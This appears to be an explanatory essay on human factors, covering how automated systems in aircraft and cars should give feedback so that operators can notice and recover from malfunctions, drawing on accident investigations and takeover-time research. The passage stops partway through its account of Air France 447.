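# Designing feedback that helps people respond when automated systems malfunction

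## Why feedback matters when automation fails

Automated systems fly aircraft, run paper mills and steer cars, and most of them still need a person ready to handle situations the system cannot. Feedback is the information the system gives that person about its own state or about the effect of what the person has just done. It matters most during a malfunction, which is any case where the system fails to do what its user relies on it to do, whether because a part broke or because the design has limits. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, began studying the subject in cockpits and industrial control rooms, and much of their recent work concerns cars.

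### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 carrying 274 people from Taipei to Los Angeles was cruising at 41,000 feet, nearly ten hours into the flight, when its outer right engine stopped producing normal thrust. When an aircraft has more thrust on its left side than on its right, it turns and rolls to the right. Pilots normally correct this with the rudder, but the 747's autopilot did not control the rudder. It could hold the wings level only by turning the pilots' control wheel to the left, and could turn it at most about 22 degrees.

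The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the accident from the flight recorder. Its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) dates the start of the trouble to 10:11:10, when three engines sped up after some turbulence and the fourth did not. The fourth engine failed completely at about 10:12:42.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left |
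| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at or near the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | at or near the limit | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

In the next 33 seconds the aircraft fell more than 10,000 feet and rolled onto its back. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet after coming out of cloud and seeing the horizon. Two people were seriously injured, and large pieces of the tail had torn away.

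The crew knew about the engine problem. The flight engineer had reported it, the first officer had pointed out the falling airspeed, and the captain was trying to stop the airspeed from falling further. They did not notice how much correction the autopilot was applying. Until about 10:14, the attitude display showed the wings level or nearly level, and the heading had drifted by only about 4 degrees. Apart from the airspeed, only the control wheel showed that the situation was getting worse, and it was not part of the captain's regular instrument scan.

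The NTSB blamed the accident on the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments, and it listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It also found that the crew had "more than enough time" to prevent the upset. Crews on two earlier flights, it noted, had handled a similar loss of thrust in the same engine and continued safely.

In the best-known retelling of the accident, by the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, the crew ran out of time, whereas the NTSB says there was time to act. The two accounts measure from different moments. The captain disconnected the autopilot 3 minutes 40 seconds after the engine first failed to respond, but only 67 seconds after the autopilot reached its limit. In the last 17 of those seconds, the bank increased from 23 to 64 degrees. The NTSB seems right, but it also concedes that the autopilot "effectively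 masked" the approaching loss of control, so for most of that time there was no cue that the captain was likely to notice.

### Norman's argument

The accident is the opening case in Norman (1989), *The "Problem" of Automation*, a paper that appeared in print in 1990. People were then blaming accidents of this kind on "overautomation". Norman thought they had the wrong culprit, and his reasoning goes roughly like this:

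1. Automation copes well with normal conditions and cannot cope with every abnormal one, so a person has to remain available.
2. That person acts on a mental model of the system, and can keep the model up to date only from what the system shows.
3. Existing automation compensates for problems without reporting that it is doing so. When the compensation runs out, the person has to start from an outdated picture.
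4. The same thing happens with no automation at all, when a human colleague fails to communicate.
5. It happens much less when colleagues talk about what they notice.
6. So the fault lies in inadequate feedback and interaction, and automation as such is not to blame.

The third premise rests on an idea from control theory. A control loop compares the actual state of a system with the desired state and corrects the difference. A pilot flying by hand is part of that loop and feels each correction, while one watching an autopilot is outside it. As a result, people who have only been supervising an automated system perform worse when they suddenly have to take over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

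Norman illustrates the fourth premise with the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft on Cape Cod. The first officer remarked that the approach was too low, and the captain did not reply. The captain was incapacitated, possibly dead, but he was the president of the airline and hardly ever replied to anyone, so the first officer could not tell from his silence that anything was wrong. When United Airlines had earlier asked captains to feign incapacitation during simulated approaches, a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

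The fifth premise draws on a fuel leak at 35,000 feet. As one wing grew lighter, the autopilot quietly turned the control wheel to compensate. The second officer mentioned a fuel reading he couldn't make sense of, which prompted the captain to look around the cockpit. He saw that the wheel was turned to one side, and the crew found that the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

Norman then asks us to imagine two captains, one who hands control to the autopilot and one who hands it to the first officer to fly by hand. From the captain's seat, both arrangements are a kind of automation. If an engine slowly lost power, the first officer would notice having to turn the wheel more and more, and would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". The autopilot would make the same corrections without indicating that anything was odd.

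This is persuasive, though Norman was still planning the experiment when he wrote and had no data for it. His own cases also show that human colleagues can fail to speak up or act, so the fair comparison is between automation and a good crew. On Flight 006, the first officer did tell the captain that the aircraft was banking right, but only at about the time the captain disconnected the autopilot, which was too late. He had been busy on the radio, with no hand on the wheel. If anything, this supports Norman's argument, because it suggests that a useful warning has to come from whoever, or whatever, is making the corrections.

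Norman himself raises the more serious difficulty, which is that the information was available in all three cases. The wheel turned in plain view of both crews. In an informal simulator rerun of the fuel leak, the second officer missed the wheel again, despite having read the report of the original incident. So "inadequate feedback" has to include information that is present but easy to overlook. This makes the thesis more plausible but also harder to test, since any missed cue can be called bad feedback after the fact. Testing it requires presenting the same information in two ways and seeing which one people act on.

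He did not claim to know what good feedback would look like. He said that any competent programmer could write an alert for a control wheel that has turned too far, but nobody knew how to build a system that would comment sensibly on the next, unforeseen anomaly. His example of what to avoid was a set of alarms that each go off at a single threshold. Designers leave feedback out, he explained, because the automation does not need it, and a designer whose task is to control some function has finished once the device controls it.

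### Bainbridge's ironies

Six years before Norman's paper, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the masking effect in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting it until the trend is beyond control. She wanted automatic systems to monitor the variables they control for unusual movement, and to fail obviously. Norman agreed with her on this, but her main concern was what years of automation do to the person who has to take over.

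Designers automate what they can, often because they consider people unreliable. Ironically, this leaves people to monitor the system and take over when something goes wrong, and automation makes them worse at both tasks.

Manual skill fades without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust a control and when. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may handle the plant like a beginner and make it swing back and forth around its target. Such an operator also has trouble interpreting the feedback, because a bad reading could come from a fault in the plant or from the operator's own misjudged correction a moment earlier. This seems to me the most awkward point for Norman, because it means the value of feedback depends partly on the skill of the person reading it.

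Operators also need time to learn what is currently happening. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from an automatic system at once doesn't have that time and must decide on minimal information.

Limited attention is another problem. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A better display does not solve this, since operators will not watch a screen for a failure that almost never comes, and neither does making them keep a log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

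If Bainbridge is right, better feedback can reveal trends that the automation hides, alert operators when their attention is useful so that nobody has to watch a dial for hours, and shorten the time they need to catch up. It cannot restore a skill that has faded or supply an understanding of the process that the operator never acquired. For those, Bainbridge prescribes practice, either some hands-on control in every shift or time in a simulator. Feedback also cannot help with failures that unfold within a few seconds, where she thinks only a reliable automatic response will work. She even speculates that a display that makes everything easy to take in might leave operators knowing less about the process, because they never have to think about it.

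Flight 006 gives some support to both authors. If a message at 10:13:10 had warned the captain that the autopilot was close to its limit, that would very likely have been enough. The wings were still nearly level, and he was trained to make the necessary rudder correction, having handled engine failures on eleven simulator flights. Two minutes later, a message would have helped little. By then the autopilot was off, and the crew, disoriented in cloud, thought the instruments had failed even though the attitude displays were correct.

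Neither paper reports a new experiment. Bainbridge draws on other people's studies of vigilance and process control, and Norman draws on three incidents, so both papers are better read as sources of hypotheses than of findings. Norman later moved closer to Bainbridge's position. In an essay on self-driving cars, he emphasizes complacency, arguing that people who supervise automation that nearly always works will come to expect it to work.

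### The basic terms, in one car

Suppose a driver is on a motorway in a car that steers itself and keeps its distance from the car ahead. At some roadworks, the lane markings have worn away, so the car's cameras can't detect them and the car begins to drift towards the barrier. This is a malfunction even though nothing in the car has broken, because the car has stopped doing the task she is relying on it to do.

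A lane symbol turning from green to grey on the dashboard is an example of feedback. *Transparency* is how far the interface lets the driver understand what the car is doing, why, and what it will do next. The grey symbol is not very transparent, because the driver can learn from it only that something has changed. A display showing that the car had lost the left-hand lane marking and was about to stop steering would be far more transparent.

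*Situation awareness* is a property of the driver, who has it if she perceives the drift and the barrier, understands that the car is no longer following the lane, and anticipates that it will hit the barrier unless she steers. Even an excellent display does not improve her situation awareness while she is looking at her phone. *Recovery* is the whole sequence in which she notices the malfunction, understands it well enough to act, and restores safe driving in time. She does not need to know that a camera was at fault. Grabbing the wheel and swerving into a lorry is a reaction, but it does not count as recovery because it does not restore safe driving.

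*Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) treats trust as a person's subjective evaluation of the car's ability to drive safely. *Calibrated trust* matches what the car can do in the present conditions, which for this driver means high trust on clear markings and low trust at the roadworks. The paper argues that the range of situations a driver has met matters more than the distance she has covered, so long experience does not guarantee calibrated trust. It supports this with an on-road study in which fifteen people used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, on ten drives along the same route over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Limits that drivers have read about but never met on the road tend to drop out of their mental model of the system.

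*Reliance* means leaving the task to the system. Reliance is behaviour that an observer can see, whereas trust has to be inferred or asked about. Suppose a driver tells a researcher that she does not trust the car near roadworks, but when she reaches them she leaves the automated steering on and answers a message. Her stated trust is well calibrated, yet she is still relying on the car. A researcher who used only a questionnaire would class her as cautious. Conversely, a driver may trust the system completely but switch it off because she enjoys driving.

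It is unclear how often people's trust in automation differs from their reliance on it. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, report that several earlier driving studies found a correlation between trust and how closely drivers monitor the car, while others found none. In their own simulator experiment with 40 drivers, trust and reliance fell together. In heavy rain, with the car swerving slightly and part of their pay apparently at stake, drivers reported less trust, watched the road more and took manual control more often. *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, a survey of people who use partly automated cars, found a similar pattern. Drivers with more trust did more other things while the car drove, and lack of trust was a main reason for switching the system off. But the survey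 relies on drivers' own accounts of their behaviour, which may be flattering.

### What Levels 2 and 3 ask of the driver

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 is the important one for feedback because the driver's job changes there.

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver must supervise it constantly. If it drifts at the roadworks, she must notice, whether or not the car gives any signal. At Level 3 she may look away and watch a video, but she must respond to a takeover request, a signal that asks her to resume control. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, approved in 2022, was the first such system on sale. Ebinger and colleagues point out that a Level 3 driver must also detect certain failures in the vehicle itself, even though she is allowed to watch a video.

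Bainbridge's paper predates both levels by decades, yet it describes the weakness of each. Level 2 requires long, uneventful watching, which the vigilance experiments show people cannot sustain. Level 3 removes that requirement, but a driver who has lost track of the road must quickly retake control. California and other states have a similar rule that a trained driver must sit at the controls of an automated car, ready to take over. In his essay on self-driving cars, Norman objects to this rule, though he grants that it sounds sensible.

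Drivers also need different feedback at the two levels. A Level 2 driver must be able to notice trouble even when the car has not detected it, while a Level 3 driver, who may be doing something else, needs a takeover request that gets her attention and leaves her enough time to respond. In a car that offers both levels, she may also make a mode error, mistaking Level 2 for Level 3 and looking away when she should be watching the road.

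## Working out what the user must be able to see

Norman's explanation for missing feedback was that the automation does not need it. Decisions about a display therefore have to start from what the user needs, and one way to do that has four steps:

1. List the malfunctions that the system could have.
2. For each malfunction, state what the user must notice, understand and do.
3. Calculate the *time budget*, which is the time between the first usable cue of the malfunction and the last moment at which action can prevent harm.
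4. Work out what information would let the user do all this, and when it has to appear.

The second step rules out much of the information that could be displayed. At the roadworks, the driver must notice the drift, understand that the car has stopped following the lane, and steer. A reading of the camera's signal quality wouldn't help her do any of these, even if it is easy to put on the dashboard.

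Each malfunction needs its own analysis, because drivers respond differently to different hazards. In *When Context Dominates* (2026), Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues had drivers in a simulator take over when they met either a pedestrian or a crash scene, while doing nothing else, holding a conversation or doing a memory task. The type of hazard affected their driving more than the extra task did. Their manoeuvres were longer and more variable with pedestrians, so a display that works well for a stationary obstacle may not be good enough for a moving one.

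### Five kinds of malfunction

For the purposes of feedback, it helps to separate five cases. They differ mainly in what the system itself can detect.

| Case | Example | What the driver must notice, understand and do | What she needs to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known limit approaching | The stretch of motorway where the automation works ends in 2 km | The automation will soon stop, and she must be driving by then | The time or distance left, and what the car will do at the limit |
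| Detected fault | The radar fails | The car has stopped keeping its distance, and she must brake when needed | Which task the car has dropped, which tasks it still does, and what she must do now |
| Gradual degradation | The car steers harder and harder against a tyre that is losing air | The car is running out of correction, and she must slow down before it does | How much the car is correcting, how fast that is growing, and the maximum |
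| Silent failure | The car follows a line of old tar as if it were a lane marking | The car's path does not fit the road, and she must override it | What the car has detected, in a form she can compare with the road |
| User mistaken about the mode | She thinks the car is steering, but only the cruise control is on | Steering is her job, and she must steer or switch modes | The current mode, and which tasks it leaves to her |

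When the car approaches a known limit, it can predict what will happen, so the driver needs to know what is coming. A detected fault comes without that warning, and the driver mainly needs to know what still works. Gradual degradation looks normal at any single moment, as it did on Flight 006.

A silent failure cannot trigger a warning, because the system has not detected that anything is wrong. The designer can only give the user a way to check. Mode confusion is different because every component works, so a fault monitor would find nothing. It still counts as a malfunction, because the driver is relying on the car to steer when it isn't.

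The same physical cause can produce different kinds of malfunction in different cars. Fog is a known limit or a gradual degradation if the car measures the current range of its sensors, and a silent failure if it doesn't. An engineer can therefore sometimes make a silent failure detectable by adding a measurement, which may help more than any improvement to the display.

### The time budget in fog

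Suppose a car is driving itself at 120 km/h when it enters fog, and its sensors can now detect obstacles only within 80 metres. The numbers are illustrative, but the US road safety regulator has investigated Tesla crashes in poor visibility.

- At 120 km/h, the car covers 33.3 metres per second.
- It reaches an obstacle 80 metres away in 80 / 33.3 = 2.4 seconds.
- If it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs v²/2a = 33.3² / (2 × 6), or about 93 metres, to stop.

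To avoid the crash, the car would therefore have to start braking 13 metres, or about 0.4 seconds, before its sensors detect the obstacle. If it brakes automatically as soon as they do, it still hits the obstacle at about 44 km/h, and if it waits for a driver who needs three seconds, it hits at full speed. Swerving may take less room than stopping, but it requires a clear lane, and nobody can see far along the next lane either.

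A warning triggered by the obstacle comes too late, regardless of its sound or wording, so the loss of visibility must trigger it instead. To stop in time, the car's sensors must detect obstacles at least as far away as the distance the car travels before braking starts plus its braking distance. This total is vt + v²/(2a), where v is the car's speed, t is the time before braking starts, and a is the deceleration.

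| Time before braking starts | Distance needed at 120 km/h | Highest speed at which 80 m is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 93 m | 112 km/h |
| 2.72 s | 183 m | 67 km/h |
| 7 s | 326 m | 37 km/h |
| 10 s | 426 m | 27 km/h |

A car that depends on its driver to brake within 2.72 seconds should therefore react when its view shrinks to 183 metres, long before the view shrinks to 80 metres. It should slow down as part of that reaction, because a lower speed lengthens the time budget whether or not the driver has looked up. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes about seven seconds to slow the car from 120 to 67 km/h.

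Some real cars give drivers far less time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two cars reached a limit of their automated steering and began to leave the lane. They issued takeover requests an average of 0.56 and 0.47 seconds, respectively, before crossing the line.

Drivers are unlikely to compensate for fog by reacting faster. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, a simulator study with 30 participants, the average reaction time was 3.12 seconds, and visibility distance had no significant effect on it.

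### How long drivers take to respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, draws on 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. Takeover time ran from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean of the 520 averages was 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

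Some of this spread has identifiable causes. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average, and drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. The slower first takeover matters for design because a driver whose car has worked perfectly for months will be taking over for the first time.

Drivers also partly choose how long they take. They took 1.35 seconds longer when they had a larger time budget, and the slowest averages came from a study that gave people a 60-second countdown. A person who takes 20 seconds when nothing is urgent may well take only four when something is. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied unhurried takeovers with 26 drivers, who either watched the system or read a newspaper. The newspaper readers were slower, and their times varied more. Wang and Zhou (2026),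 in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, report that times in the 2017 study ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

Designing for the average takeover time would be a mistake, even if the average is for the right conditions, because takeover times are skewed to the right, with a minority of drivers taking much longer than the rest. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a set of slides on the 129 studies, Martens and Zhang (2020) warn that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages suggest, and that collisions are the outliers of the distribution.

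Adding a fixed safety margin to the average does not solve this. Zhang and colleagues found that the average and the standard deviation rise together, with a correlation of 0.82, so the margin would be smallest relative to the spread in the conditions where drivers are slowest.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) covers an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which drivers at 120 km/h had seven seconds to respond. In medium traffic, young drivers who were talking on the phone took 3.70 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.97. Most of this literature measures the time budget up to the obstacle or other limit. On that measure, a car braking at 6 m/s² would need the last 93 metres to stop, leaving drivers 4.2 seconds to start braking. If the times followed a normal distribution, about three in ten of these drivers would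 have started too late to stop. They could still have steered around the obstacle if the next lane was free.

The risk of a collision can also keep rising after the driver first brakes. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 recordings of drivers taking over from Level 2 systems on real roads. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 per cent of those, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than it had in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, it reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off, partly because a car keeps closing in until the braking takes effect. The distances in the table above assume full braking from the first instant, so they are on the low side.

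Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found recommended time budgets of between 5 and 15 seconds. They propose setting the budget case by case, by adding a buffer to the driver's predicted takeover time. They put the average takeover time at 2.65 seconds and, by subtracting typical takeover times from the recommended budgets, the average buffer at 6 seconds.

There is some reason to doubt these recommendations. In eight of the eleven experiments that the review compares, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. Finding that seven seconds works better than four doesn't show that seven is enough. But more time is not always better. The review warns that a very early request can look like a false alarm, and drivers may then ignore it.

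In the University of Southampton's announcement of his study with Eriksson, *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Neville Stanton said the challenge is "accommodating the full range of response times". No single number covers that range, so it is more sensible to allow the time a slow driver needs in the conditions at hand, perhaps the 95th percentile, and have the car slow down or stop by itself for anyone slower.

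### The transparency model

Once the designer knows what the driver must understand and how long she has, the last step is to choose what information to show. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) provides a useful checklist from the US Army Research Laboratory, which was developing displays for soldiers who supervise robots and drones. It divides what an interface can reveal about an automated agent into three levels, modelled on the three parts of situation awareness: perceiving, understanding and anticipating.

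**Level 1 covers the agent's current state, actions, goals and plans.** In the fog, the display might show that the car is steering, can see 80 metres ahead and is slowing to 65 km/h.

**Level 2 is the reasoning behind the plan,** including the constraints the agent considered. Here, the car is slowing because it could not otherwise stop within the distance it can see. In one of the report's own examples, a map uses larger icons for vehicles that can reach a target sooner, and each icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. An operator can then see at a glance why the agent passed over the closest vehicle.

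**Level 3 is the projected outcome and its uncertainty**, including how likely the agent's plan is to succeed. For example, the car might indicate that it can continue at this speed but will probably ask the driver to take over within a minute if the fog thickens.

The levels of transparency are unrelated to the SAE levels of automation, and a display does not have to include all of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning. The time available can determine which levels to include. A driver with half a minute can use an explanation about the fog, but one with four seconds needs to know what to do. Reading each addition also takes up some of the time it is supposed to save.

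They also say that designers should not expect transparency to increase trust. If the system is unreliable, a good display makes people trust it less. The fog display works if it makes the driver trust the car less, which is a problem for a manufacturer that judges its displays by how confident customers feel.

The report's advice on how to show uncertainty is its most tentative, because the studies it reviews disagree. It recommends ranges over single probabilities, and graphics over numbers. In one air traffic control study, showing the range of uncertainty around the automation's planned speed and heading worked better than giving a single probability. Adding the projected path did not significantly improve accuracy. For the fog example, this suggests showing a shaded band on a distance scale rather than a message such as "73% confidence", which doesn't make clear what the figure refers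 to.

The model is a way of sorting information, and the 2014 report does not test it. In *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2018), Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, several of whom had co-written the 2014 report, reviewed the projects that had used the model. They concluded that it was an effective tool for calibrating trust, though they were assessing their own work.

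Its main weakness for malfunctions is that all three levels describe the agent's own assessment. If the car wrongly calculates that its sensors can see 200 metres, it will display a state, a reason and a forecast that are all wrong but consistent with one another. The driver can catch the mistake only by comparing the display with something independent of the car's calculations.

### Displaying the constraints of the work

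Ecological interface design starts from the work and leaves aside the agent's reasoning. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) developed it in *Ecological Interface Design* for nuclear power stations and other industrial plants. Their reason for developing it is also an objection to the four-step procedure above.

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, control room designers tended to choose a set of events and work out what information operators would need to diagnose each one. This method leaves out events that nobody anticipated, which, according to Vicente and Rasmussen, are the main cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems.

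Their alternative uses the constraints that a working system obeys. In a water tank, for instance, the change in level equals the inflow minus the outflow. If the gauges show equal flows but a falling level, the constraint is broken, so there is a leak or a faulty gauge. An operator can see this even if nobody predicted the leak, but only if the display includes both flows and the level. Since nobody knows in advance which constraint will break, the display has to cover all those that matter for the system's goals.

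To find them, designers describe the same plant at several levels of abstraction. For process control, Vicente and Rasmussen use five:

- the purposes of the plant
- the flows of mass and energy that serve those purposes
- the functions that produce the flows
- the components that carry out the functions
- the appearance and location of the components

An operator can start at the top, find the purpose that is in trouble and follow the links down to the part responsible.

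They also want people to be able to see a broken constraint without calculating anything. In an early experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, people judged sizes either by eye or by arithmetic. More of those who used arithmetic got the exact answer, but their answers varied more than ten times as much because some of their errors were huge. For a driver with only a few seconds to respond, a judgement that is always roughly right is the better choice.

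In the fog, the constraint is that the car must be able to stop within the distance it can see. An ecological display could show two bars on the same scale, one for the stopping distance and one for the clear view ahead. When the first bar is longer than the second, the car is going too fast. The same display would work for low sun, a dirty lens or the brow of a hill, even if the designer hadn't thought of them. With the transparency model, someone has to design the car to report fog as the reason.

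The two approaches are compatible, and Chen and colleagues recommend ecological displays for presenting their own levels without overloading the operator. But the two approaches handle a silent failure differently. The ecological display's two bars give the driver something to compare with what she sees through the windscreen. If the bar for the clear view extends to 200 metres and she can barely see the next bridge, the car's estimate may be wrong. This check isn't perfect, since radar can detect some things that she can't. And if the estimate is wrong and she doesn't look, the ecological display misleads her as much as any other.

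So the designer should add a step to the four: after listing the malfunctions, they should list the relationships that must hold for the system to be safe, and check that the user can see every quantity involved. A car has only a few such quantities, including room to stop, grip on the road and position in the lane.

The method may not work as well in cars as it does in control rooms. Vicente and Rasmussen assume highly skilled operators who have used the same interface for years, whereas a driver may have rented the car that morning. They also concede that people may miss or misinterpret the information in front of them, and a Level 3 driver who is watching a film will not see the bars.

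## Responding to input and showing the current mode

A driver who has just pressed a button wants to know whether it worked. Useful feedback to an input establishes four things:

1. whether the system received the input
2. how the system interpreted it
3. what changed as a result
4. whether the user is getting what she wanted

Suppose the driver on the motorway presses a button to turn on automated steering. A click shows only that the button went down. If the car has turned on cruise control instead, she needs a message that names the function that is on. If the steering can't start until the cameras find the lane, she needs to see that it hasn't started yet. She wants the car to stay in its lane, and the best evidence that it is doing so is the road, provided she is looking at it.

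Before he wrote about automation, Norman used two terms for this in *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988). The *gulf of execution* is the gap between what a person wants to do and the actions a device offers. The *gulf of evaluation* is the gap between what the device shows and what the person needs to know to judge whether the action worked. The four items above mostly concern evaluation, but feedback about a failed attempt can also show the user what to do instead.

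*Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles* (Kim, 2024) describes an on-road test in Gothenburg that shows both gulfs. Sixteen drivers used a Volvo that offered Level 2 and Level 3 driving automation. To start Level 3, they had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel while a bar on the display filled up. Although the test leader explained this beforehand, ten of the sixteen let go too early, and four of them kept making the mistake.

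Taking control back required the same long press. Some drivers only put their hands on the wheel, probably assuming that this was enough, which was a reasonable guess. In *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024) asked 838 drivers how they would take over when the car requested it, and allowed several answers. 73% chose putting their hands on the wheel, and only 34% chose pressing a button.

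One of the Volvo's two alternative displays showed "please take over", and the other added an instruction to press and hold the buttons. Kim reports 16 failures to take back control with the first display and 3 with the second. The thesis gives the same figures for a different error, starting Level 3 where it was unavailable, but according to its text only four drivers did that. The figures are therefore probably for the failed takeovers, for which the text also describes the first display as worse. The instruction seems to have helped, though the researchers did not set out to compare the displays.

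### Response times

In 1968, Robert Miller, a psychologist at IBM, proposed limits on how long a computer could take to respond to different kinds of input. Jakob Nielsen, a usability specialist, popularised three of them in *Usability Engineering* (1993). The last column of the table below shows how far a car travels within each limit.

| Delay | Effect on a computer user | Distance at 120 km/h |
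|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | The response feels immediate | 3.3 m |
| 1 s | The user notices the delay but keeps her train of thought | 33 m |
| 10 s | The user's attention is about to wander off | 333 m |

These limits describe how a delay affects someone waiting at a screen. A slow response in an office wastes the user's time, but the document is still there when the response arrives. In a car, the time budget sets the deadline. The car in the fog reached an obstacle 2.4 seconds after detecting it, so a one-second response uses more than a third of the available time.

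An icon that lights up within 0.1 seconds doesn't help a driver who is watching the road until she glances down, but she can feel a vibration in the wheel without looking. A tenth of a second may be too slow for steering, even if it is fast enough for a menu, because she makes small corrections continuously. If the car responds late, she may add a second correction before she feels the effect of the first, and then overshoot.

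A quick response can also be wrong. If the car needs a second to find the lane markings, a display that reads "steering on" as soon as the driver presses the button is false for that second. The car should acknowledge the press at once but change the mode display only when control actually changes.

The response-time limits from office settings are still useful for deciding how quickly a system should acknowledge input. A driver who presses a button and gets no response for a second or two may press it again, and if the same button turns the function on and off, the second press cancels the first.

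### Mode errors

The same button can do different things at different times if a system has modes, which are states that determine what the system controls and how it interprets input. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the example of a universal remote control. Someone presses the power button to turn on the DVD player but turns off the television, because the remote was in television mode. Some people, including pilots, get so tired of this that they go back to using a separate remote for each device.

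A *mode error* is an action that would have been right in another mode. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, points out that a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes. A designer can therefore make the mode easier to track or remove the mode.

The best-known study of the problem in aviation is *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (Sarter and Woods, 1995). Sarter and Woods argue that a system with many modes lets its operator choose the best one for the situation, but also requires the operator to know more about how the system works and to keep track of which mode it is in and what it is doing in that mode. They call this tracking *mode awareness*.

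On a simple device, the mode changes only when the user changes it. On a modern airliner, the automation can also change the mode when the aircraft reaches a target altitude, or to prevent a dangerous speed. A pilot can therefore get into trouble by failing to intervene, which is harder to notice than pressing the wrong button.

### Air Inter 148 and Asiana 214

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The approach required a 3.3-degree descent, or about 800 feet per minute at that speed, but the aircraft was descending at about 3,300 feet per minute.

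A320 pilots used one knob to set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode, and read the value in one window. The window showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as −3.3 and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as −33. Labels showed the mode, but a pilot who checked only the digits could easily mistake one for the other.

The French commission of inquiry could not determine with certainty why the descent was so steep. It thought it fairly probable that the crew had confused the modes or selected the wrong value, and highly unlikely that the control panel had failed. A slide by SA Technologies, a company that specialises in situation awareness, likewise lists the accident as a "possible" mode awareness error, although writers on design often present it as a proven mode error.

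Whatever the cause, the commission found that the crew had not noticed that the aircraft was descending about four times too fast, with its nose unusually low and its speed increasing. They were busy lining up with the runway and preparing the aircraft to land. Airbus later changed the window to show the rate in four digits, which makes a wrong interpretation easier to see when the pilot enters the value.

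Asiana Airlines Flight 214 is a clearer case. On 6 July 2013, the Boeing 777 hit the sea wall in front of the runway while landing at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people on board died. The NTSB's accident report (2014) describes how the aircraft lost its automatic speed control.

The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change to descend faster. But the target altitude was set to 3,000 feet, above the aircraft, so the autopilot began a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle normally adjusts the engines to hold a chosen speed, but pulling the levers back in flight level change switched it to a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where they are. The pilot thought it was still protecting his speed, which fell from the intended 137 knots to about 103.

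The NTSB's probable causes include the pilot's unintended deactivation of the speed control, the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed and their delay in abandoning the approach. The NTSB also found that the complexity of the automation, and its inadequate description in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training, made a mode error more likely.

The display showed the word HOLD where pilots are supposed to check the mode, on the same screen as the airspeed. But "hold" doesn't make clear what the autothrottle is holding, and it could even reassure a pilot who wants a steady speed. "Autothrottle not controlling speed" would have been better. Jef Raskin, an interface designer, argued that a mode causes trouble when the user isn't attending to it. On that view, even a better label would have needed something to draw the crew's attention to it.

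### Air France 447

Feedback can also mislead by stopping. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. To recover, a pilot has to lower the nose.

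The stall warning depended on measurements of the angle of attack. The system rejected them as invalid whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to be reliable. So when the stall became extreme and the measured speed dropped very low, the warning stopped. If the pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the measurements could become valid again and the warning could return. It could stop again if the pilot made the mistake of raising the nose.

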